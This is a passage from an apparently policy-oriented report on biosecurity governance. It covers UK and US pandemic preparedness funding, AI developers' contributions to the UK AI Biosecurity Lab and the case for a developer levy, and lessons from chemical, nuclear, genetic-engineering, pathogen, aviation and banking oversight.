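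In the United States, BARDA supports the development of medical countermeasures, and the Strategic National Stockpile holds emergency supplies. The stockpile had too few masks for essential workers when COVID-19 arrived. A February 2026 report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) urged Congress to renew and fund the core programmes in the country's main preparedness law.

Britain has committed £1 billion to a network of laboratories, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, and Moderna has opened an mRNA vaccine plant in the country. However, Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm* reports that the new centre in Surrey should start work only in 2033–34, which will be too late to help if the next few years are the most dangerous.

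Governments tend to spend far more after a pandemic begins than before. In 2023 The Stack quoted Paul Blakeley of the Tony Blair Institute, who compared £1.5 billion of promised British biosecurity funding with the roughly £410 billion of public money the country spent responding to COVID-19.

### Which parts a foundation can start

Snyder-Beattie would prefer governments to carry out his plan, but thinks a group of philanthropists could do much of it without them. The next table divides the work by what each can do.

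| Pillar | A foundation can | A government has to |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Redesign the mask and stockpile 30 million | Cover the whole population and replace masks as they expire |
| Protected buildings | Test vapours and filters, and publish an emergency guide | Set building codes and upgrade schools and hospitals |
| Detection | Prove the method at a few dozen sites | Run a permanent national system and act on its warnings |
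| Medical countermeasures | Fund neglected research | Approve products, buy doses for everyone and organise vaccination |

A large foundation could afford to stockpile masks for essential workers at $10 each, since Snyder-Beattie's programme had already given away hundreds of millions of dollars. But the foundation would need to know who runs the power stations and water plants, and how to reach them in an emergency. Governments are more likely to have that information. A private stockpile could also give ministers an excuse not to build their own.

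RAND and the Bipartisan Commission both divide the work between the public and private sectors. RAND wants government and industry to collaborate, and warns that several of its measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. The Commission calls on the United States to work with industry and other countries and invest in surveillance, countermeasures and attribution. But it doesn't say how much to spend or who should pay for what, which makes it hard to hold anyone to the plan.

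The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* describes the Commission as a privately funded group of former policymakers. RAND discloses that its work on AI and biosecurity is partly funded by gifts recommended by Coefficient Giving, Snyder-Beattie's employer, and says that donors have no influence over its findings. RAND's backing for stronger outbreak response is therefore not wholly independent support for his plan, though the case for early warning is convincing without it.

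### What AI developers now contribute

The newest joint arrangement is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that the government announced on October 24, 2026. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The terms below come from the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

| Contributor | Value | Form |
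|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research | No sum given | Research collaboration and scientific AI tools |

The £300 million therefore includes only £100 million of government money, and the companies are contributing credits rather than cash. Credits will be useful to a laboratory that relies on AI models, but they can't pay for a virologist, a sequencing machine or a dose of vaccine. They probably also cost the companies less than their face value. If each £1 of credit costs a developer 50p to provide, the companies' contribution will cost them at most £100 million, about as much as taxpayers are providing. The government hopes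 that philanthropists will add more.

The arrangement creates a mild conflict of interest, because the government will depend on companies whose models its AI Security Institute also tests. The lab's announced work doesn't include regulating AI, but the conflict would become serious if ministers hesitated to restrict a model because the lab was using it.

Developers support biodefence in other ways too. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs launched a programme in July 2026 to help governments and scientists prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and have built more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient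 to AI, though only part of the money will go to biodefence.

In late 2025 OpenAI also joined a $30 million investment in Valthos, which makes software to identify biological threats, and led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, which develops defences against them. Start-ups like these can move faster than a ministry, but their main customers are likely to be governments. If governments don't buy their products, private investors will eventually stop funding them.

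### Whether developers should pay for defence

TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said no company can sufficiently reduce dangers such as new biological threats on its own, and that society as a whole will have to respond. He is right that companies can't do all the work, since no AI company can vaccinate a country, but that doesn't mean the public should pay for all of it. Developers and their customers get most of the profit and convenience from AI, and if it makes a pandemic more likely, everyone else has to buy extra protection.

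The main difficulty is that the same defences also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which AI developers did not cause. One rough way to divide the cost is by AI's share of pandemic risk. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that there is about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years, or about 2.7% a year. Righetti's estimates imply that AI could add 0.85 percentage points to that annual risk, which would be just under a quarter of the new total.

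On those figures, developers would owe about $800 million of the $3.4 billion needed to give every American a respirator. Spread over 20 years, that is $40 million a year, or $8 million a year for each of five leading companies, which they could easily afford. But the two estimates cover different kinds of pandemic, and Righetti's range is so wide that AI's share could be anything from nothing to more than 80%. Legislators would have to choose a figure and revise it as evidence improved.

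Voluntary contributions avoid that argument, but they come from companies that already take the danger seriously, and those companies decide what to give. A compulsory levy would also charge careless developers, and the government could spend the money on masks instead of model credits. A flat levy would raise money without making anyone more careful, so the rate should fall for developers whose safeguards pass an independent test. A levy would be hard to collect from a foreign company that gives its model away and sells nothing in the country.

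Paying for defence shouldn't entitle a company to weaken its safeguards. Respirators and vaccines save lives only after people have begun to fall ill, and some will die before the respirators reach them.

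## Industries that policed themselves: chemicals, nuclear power and early genetic engineering

Most of the private safeguards described so far are too new for anyone to know how well they will last, but three other fields have longer records. Chemical companies, nuclear power operators and the first genetic engineers understood their work better than officials did, and they wrote or helped write the rules they followed. The table compares the main scheme in each field.

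| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Responsible Care, from 1988 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Federal research guidelines, from 1976 |
| Who knew most | The companies | The operators | The scientists |
| Who set the standard | A trade association | The institute, above a legal minimum set by a regulator | Scientists proposed it and a funding agency adopted it |
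| Who checked | Each company checked itself; outside auditors from 2005 | The institute and the regulator | Committees at each institution, under the funding agency |
| Sanction | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, closure by the regulator | Loss of grants; nothing for companies |
| Record | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members | No American accident as serious since 1979 | No known outbreak, though the danger may have been small |

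### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls showing that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that few people distinguished one company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Nash, who has studied such programmes, finds that trade associations police their members' environmental practices only in industries the public distrusts.

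Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no performance targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose the amount, and saving office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and antitrust law limited the other penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

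King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Manufacturers had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the normal amount for its size and type by subtracting the second from the first. They counted a firm as improving if its facilities became cleaner relative to others like them.

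Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, and in the main analyses they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. This second method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it can't rule out that the programme did harm, but neither method showed any sign that it helped. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could report a large, real reduction that the programme had not caused.

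Later research mostly supports this result for pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, though still worth about $180 million a year.

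One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, companies will voluntarily take more care to prevent harm to themselves than harm to others. A pandemic is more like pollution, since it would mostly harm people outside the company.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, partly because critics wanted independent oversight. Another reason, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, was that the law had caught up with the programme. In 1988, 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did.

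Third-party certification doesn't seem to have helped much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about relying on private auditors of AI developers. An auditor who confirms that a company has the required procedures hasn't shown that they work, so an audit of a biological classifier should measure how many dangerous requests get through.

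Responsible Care is the closest of the three cases to AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks. In both, companies choose their own targets and judge their own progress. But the chemical industry had well over a thousand firms, so a careless one could hide more easily than one of the roughly five leading AI developers could. On the other hand, outsiders could measure the chemical industry's emissions only because the law made companies report them, and no such public data exist on how often AI models give dangerous biological help.

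### What happened when a security law lapsed

Responsible Care dealt mainly with pollution and accidents. From 2007 a federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), dealt with terrorists who might attack a chemical site or steal from it. The government classed about 3,200 of about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. About 35% of inspections found security deficiencies, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*.

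In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but the Senate did not take up the bill before the law expired on July 28 (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). Senator Rand Paul had blocked it. He argued that every company already has an incentive to protect its hazardous chemicals (Axios, *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program*, 2023). He also said in a speech that companies had to insure their plants before the government got involved (ICIS, *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, 2024).

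A company has good reason to insure a $100 million plant against an attack. But if a thief steals chemicals and makes a bomb in another city, the plant is unharmed and the owner's property insurer pays nothing. The incentive Paul described is therefore weaker for theft than for an attack, and theft is the closer parallel to someone misusing an AI model or a piece of DNA.

The companies wanted the programme back, mainly because they can't check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they aren't allowed to see. CFATS had checked about 500,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals and found 13 who were on the list. Murray, who was then in charge of chemical security at CISA, the federal agency that ran CFATS, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that about 36,000 employees went unchecked in the first four months after the lapse.

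The programme had still not returned when auditors reviewed it in September 2026. GAO's *Chemical Security* explains that high-risk sites now decide on their own security, and that CISA can neither inspect them nor order them to fix a weakness. The agency still offers voluntary help, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 within a year, and it has stopped most site assessments. Companies said they had lost contacts they trusted to discuss their weaknesses with. GAO recommended a voluntary way to check staff against the watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security rejected this, saying it would raise legal and practical problems without a regulatory programme behind it.

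Nobody has measured how much less secure the sites have become. GAO describes no attack since the lapse, but attacks were rare before it too, so three quiet years are weak evidence that companies can manage alone. The watchlist problem is clearer and applies directly to biology. An AI developer that vets scientists for access to a powerful model can confirm their employer and their research, but it can't find out whether the government suspects them of terrorism. A government can check this cheaply, as CISA did for about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person.

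### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power, even at well-run plants. Later that year the companies that ran the country's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team of about 20, some borrowed from other operators, to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching how people run and maintain the reactor, then discusses the problems with the managers. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the executive responsible for a badly run plant has to face peers whose own businesses it puts at risk.

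In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the success of the nuclear industry's self-regulation surprising. The title refers to the risk that one operator's accident could ruin them all. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how peer pressure worked, but they can't separate its effect from that of tougher regulation. A history paper, *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, gives much of the credit to reforms at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

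The NRC's power to close plants also reinforced peer pressure, since an operator that ignored INPO risked losing its right to run its reactor. King and Lenox, who repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered the plant to shut.

The operators also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore costs an operator money before any accident happens, and the other operators have a reason to want honest grades because they share the losses.

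Even this system can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years when both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

Like nuclear operators, leading AI developers are few in number, and a disaster involving one would damage them all. They could copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by having specialists from several companies test each developer's biological safeguards, then showing every chief executive how the companies ranked. The Frontier Model Forum would be a suitable host for these tests.

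However, a reactor can't move abroad and nobody may run one without a licence, whereas inspectors can't see who runs an AI model once its developer has published the weights. Nuclear operators also faced little competition, since most had a regional monopoly and regulated prices, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. AI developers who helped each other in this way would be showing their safeguards to their closest rivals. Above all, no AI regulator yet has the NRC's power to shut down a company that ignores its peers. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises King's later view that effective programmes need pressure from governments or campaigners, and usually impartial checks.

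Regulation did not relieve nuclear operators of responsibility for running their plants safely. Philip Clark, an executive at the company that owned Three Mile Island, wrote that a utility can't delegate its primary responsibility for safety and that regulation doesn't diminish it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI*. He meant the responsibility to do the safety work and answer for it. The NRC still set the legal minimum.

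### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an accident between the operators and the public. It encouraged private companies to build reactors at a time when insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress extended it in 2024 for another 40 years. It works in three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the reactor that had the accident | $500 million |
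| Second | The operators of every reactor, including that one | Up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments |
| Third | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the first two layers come to about $15.5 billion, plus a possible surcharge for legal costs. The law caps operators' liability at that amount and provides that Congress will consider further help for victims. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

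The cap leaves a large part of the risk with the public. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about ¥21.5 trillion (then almost $200 billion), more than 12 times what American operators would have to pay under it.

The second layer is the most useful part for AI. Every operator would pay for another's accident, so each has a financial reason to support strict inspections. If five leading developers each promised about $3.1 billion, they would have a fund of the same size and a similar interest in one another's safeguards.

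A fund of that size would cover about 0.2% of the cost of an $8 trillion pandemic. It might compensate the victims of a small, contained outbreak, but for a biological catastrophe it would be useful almost entirely as a way to get developers to watch one another. Deciding when to pay would also be harder than in nuclear power, because the AI model behind an attack may stay unknown, while a failed reactor is easy to identify. And a developer outside the scheme could cause the disaster without having paid into the fund, which can't happen in American nuclear power because the law requires the operators of all large reactors to take part.

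### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of prominent researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

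About 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that research should resume under restrictions, with stronger containment for riskier experiments and a continued halt to the most dangerous ones. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, cites Berg's recollection that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause.

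The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the committee's appeal. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments outright. Institutions that took NIH money had to set up committees to review the work, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval.

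The NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. A few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all laboratories within their limits. Elsewhere NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily. Many did, partly to reassure the public and to discourage Congress from passing a stricter law. The 2026 screening policy for synthetic DNA also doesn't bind companies that take no federal money.

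No known outbreak has come from the experiments that worried the scientists at Asilomar, but that may be due more to the experiments' low risk than to the guidelines. Researchers soon concluded that most of the work was less dangerous than they had feared, and NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. The case is good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions quickly and keep to them for a while, but much weaker evidence that such precautions would contain a severe danger.

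The scientists also had little money at stake. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976, and a researcher who joined the pause risked losing a discovery to a rival but not a business. Vermeer notes that a pause in AI research proposed in 2023 failed at once, and that many of its signatories ignored it. He attributes the difference mainly to consensus, since the geneticists agreed that the risks were real even when they disagreed about what to do. AI developers are closer to such a consensus in 2026, but they have far more to lose from pausing than Berg and his colleagues did.

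A voluntary norm also works only if everyone who could break it complies. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genomes, despite his government's rules and repeated appeals from other scientists. Some researchers knew of his plans and did not stop him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others but did not prevent the experiment.

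Asilomar is an even more serious warning about weapons. Five Soviet scientists attended, and their delegation joined the consensus while their government was secretly building up a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Vermeer deliberately leaves weapons out of this comparison and treats early recombinant DNA research as having no dual use. That fairly describes what the meeting discussed, but it makes the case less useful for judging how well scientists' agreements protect against a state that intends to cheat.

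### Which comparison fits which model

Vermeer also studied nuclear weapons, the internet and encryption, and concluded that no single case fits all of AI. He suggests borrowing from nuclear governance if dangerous AI requires substantial resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor. If almost anyone can build dangerous AI, he thinks genetic engineering is the better guide, because governments would have to rely more on shared norms and on partnerships with the people doing the work.

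By this test, the most capable closed models are closer to the nuclear case, since only a few companies can afford to train them. Open-weight models fit less well because they are expensive to create but almost free to copy. Vermeer's chapter on encryption describes what can happen when a government tries to control a technology like that.

American officials treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. They had some support at first from academics, whom they had consulted about the security risks in 1979. That support faded as banks and online shops came to need encryption and felt excluded from the decisions. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. There is also some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The government removed most of the controls within a few years of a critical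 report in 1996.

Because of this history, Vermeer advises against any policy that relies heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights. The export controls that shut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026 avoided this problem because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

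## Technologies supervised by the state: dangerous pathogens, aircraft and banking

Governments have more control over organisations they can inspect, license and close. Aircraft makers, banks and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens work under detailed public rules with serious penalties, but they still do most of the daily safety work themselves. Some of the laboratories are government-owned, which has caused separate problems.

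### Who may keep a dangerous pathogen

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the American rules to May 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail from a private culture collection. No law stopped him from having them. The collection's staff became suspicious when he complained about the delivery, and they alerted the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police recovered the vials unopened.

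Congress responded with a law in April 1996, and the CDC's rules took effect a year later. The rules covered a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, but only laboratories that shipped or received them had to register. A laboratory that already had anthrax and did not ship it or receive more did not have to register.

That gap became obvious after anthrax letters were sent to politicians and journalists in 2001. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, the CDC had only a partial list. In June 2002 Congress passed a statute requiring anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register. Interim rules took effect in February 2003, less than eight months later. The final rules came out in March 2005, but the delay did little harm to security because the interim rules already applied to every laboratory.

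The CDC and APHIS, an inspection service within the agriculture department, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. To join, a laboratory must list its pathogens, its planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. It needs approval for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

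The FBI checks the records of everyone on the access list. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, and the government can refuse anyone the police or intelligence services reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval. The programme turned away 18 people that year, seven because of their immigration status.

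AI developers cannot access the government's watchlist, but Congress could let them use this system by sending the FBI the names of people who apply for their least restricted biology models. Many of these applicants may already have clearance to handle dangerous pathogens.

### Effects on safety and research

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 88 losses and 639 releases of dangerous pathogens, and no thefts. A release may mean no more than that a worker was exposed. Investigators confirmed one of the losses, a shipment that a courier's facility had destroyed. In 2024 laboratories again reported no thefts, and none of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The 2024 total is three times the earlier yearly average of about 91 releases and came from fewer laboratories, so reporting has probably improved or the definition has widened.

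The programme says that work with select agents in registered laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made any member of the public ill since 2003. That claim doesn't cover workers who fell ill and survived. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, and the university failed to report it. The CDC suspended the university's select agent work in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

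This is a good record, but we can't tell from it how much the rules contributed, because thefts were rare before them too. The rules also have limited reach. Morse notes that people with some training can find many of the listed organisms in nature. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a legal study, adds that for synthetic DNA the rules cover only whole genomes, which leaves the rest to screening by DNA suppliers.

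Scientists complained that the rules made research slower and more expensive. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Morse also cites a comparison of the number of scientific papers per million dollars of funding for regulated pathogens and for an unregulated bacterium.

| Organism | Under the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
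|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The gap between anthrax and the unregulated bacterium is large, but the rules probably don't explain all of it. Funding for anthrax research rose sharply after the attacks, and some of it may have gone into expensive animal studies. The number of papers published each year on anthrax and Ebola also rose. In a later survey, 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system. Morse is not neutral, since he worked for the CDC and helped design the original rules. But he reports the complaints fairly and says the evidence is weak on both sides.

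### When the government inspects itself

The FBI's chief suspect in the anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was a government scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that he sent the letters alone, using spores derived from a flask he had created and looked after. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the case. A 2011 National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

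If the Justice Department is right, registering every laboratory would not have prevented the attack. The authorities already knew about the Army laboratory, and Ivins would probably have passed a criminal records check. In 2012 the government therefore required laboratories that handle the 13 most dangerous agents to keep assessing whether staff remain suitable and to teach them to recognise warning signs in colleagues. Only the laboratory can do this, because an inspector who visits once a year won't notice that someone has changed.

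Federal laboratories have also been careless. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years, according to Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017). In 2014, officials found decades-old vials of smallpox in a government storage room.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the select agent programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw. The CDC and APHIS, which run the programme, also run laboratories. They had agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, but APHIS inspected its own at least three times in 2015, The Express Tribune reported. Inspectors were also overworked, and an expert in physical security had to inspect ventilation systems.

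The two agencies have since acted on all 11 of GAO's recommendations. Before each inspection, they check that neither is leading an inspection of its own laboratory, and they paid for an outside review of their independence. The Federal Select Agent Program now issues reports fairly quickly, taking 19 working days on average in 2025. But the programme is still part of two agencies that run laboratories.

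Britain went further after an accident of its own. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaky drains at a research site in Surrey and infected nearby farms. The farming ministry both regulated the government-funded institute there and was one of its major customers. After an official review, Britain moved inspections from the ministry to its independent health and safety agency.

### A treaty without inspectors

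Rules for laboratories do nothing to stop a government that wants biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, so the United States settled for a treaty without them. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 because he thought their effects were too unpredictable to be of much military use. Inspections would have been hard anyway, because a factory that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. A small sample can also grow into a large stock within days, so inspectors can't track microbes by weight as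 they track uranium.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians, along with Britain and the United States, but it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes two accidents that Moscow concealed. Smallpox escaped from a weapons site in 1971 and killed three people, and in 1979 anthrax from a production plant killed seventy in Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed the second outbreak on tainted meat until 1992. No private company has an equivalent record, so any proposal for governments to lead on biological risk also needs to address the risks that governments themselves create.

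From 1995 negotiators tried to add a system of checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference was suspended for a year.

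American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits because they feared that inspectors would learn their production methods. That fear was reasonable for firms whose value lies in a strain or a process, but it didn't have to rule out visits. The chemical industry had faced the same problem a few years earlier and helped negotiators design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, including rules that let a plant cover up trade secrets before inspectors enter. Commercial secrecy also wasn't the only obstacle. American officials doubted that visits to declared sites would reveal hidden ones, and some developing countries wanted looser export controls in return for their agreement.

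The doubt about visits was partly justified, but visits can reveal a good deal when the visitors already have a tip-off. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes by agreement and came away more convinced that the weapons programme existed. Their tip-off had come from a Soviet scientist who had defected.

Since 2022 a working group has been discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and compliance and verification are one of its seven topics. At its August 2026 session the group made progress on a body to review new science but remained deeply divided over controls on trade in biological materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). After that session it had five days of negotiation left. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working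 Group* (2026) gives December as the deadline. A review conference will consider the group's recommendations in 2027, but a single government can block any recommendation because the members decide by consensus.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. AI might help analysts spot suspicious purchases or publications, but it can't make a government open a laboratory to inspectors. A treaty on AI models would face a similar dispute, because developers would worry about showing foreign inspectors how their models and safeguards work.

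### Aircraft makers that approve their own work

No American airline may fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has long delegated much of the checking, and since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has approved documents and tests on its behalf. While the FAA was reviewing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in this unit and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

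Delegation saves the government money and lets people who know the aircraft do the checks. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines also had an excellent safety record during the years of delegation.

In October 2018 and March 2019, however, two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Three inquiries looked at how the FAA came to certify the design.

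The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not understand how much it had changed. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge it independently, and saw signs that Boeing's in-house reviewers were under undue pressure.

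The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 gives examples of that pressure. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the in-house reviewers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test. The committee also blamed FAA managers for sometimes overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected.

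Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as flight-control software, and the FAA has to review the critical safety assumptions before it delegates the related work. The FAA approves each in-house reviewer and gives them an adviser within the agency. Reviewers can contact the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with them breaks the law, although Boeing still employs its own reviewers.

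An expert committee ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made reviewers more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts needed to hold the panel in place. This was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence about the certification reforms. The accident did make the FAA more willing to intervene, and the agency limited Boeing's monthly production of the aircraft.

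The FAA delegates mainly because an aircraft has thousands of parts that need approval. That reason is much weaker for AI, since so few major models come out each year that a regulator could test them all for biological danger itself. Like the FAA, though, the regulator would depend on developers to report what had changed since the last test. A version of the Boeing problem could easily recur if a company made a model more capable after the government had examined it.

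### What banks' customer checks have achieved

Banks have the longest experience of watching customers for a government. An American bank must identify each customer, monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), usually within 30 days. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about a report and protects it from being sued for making one.

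FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 financial year. The best data on banks' internal monitoring comes from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. In 2017 the 19 banks in the survey reviewed about 16 million alerts, filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports and spent $2.4 billion on compliance. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on only 4% of the reports.

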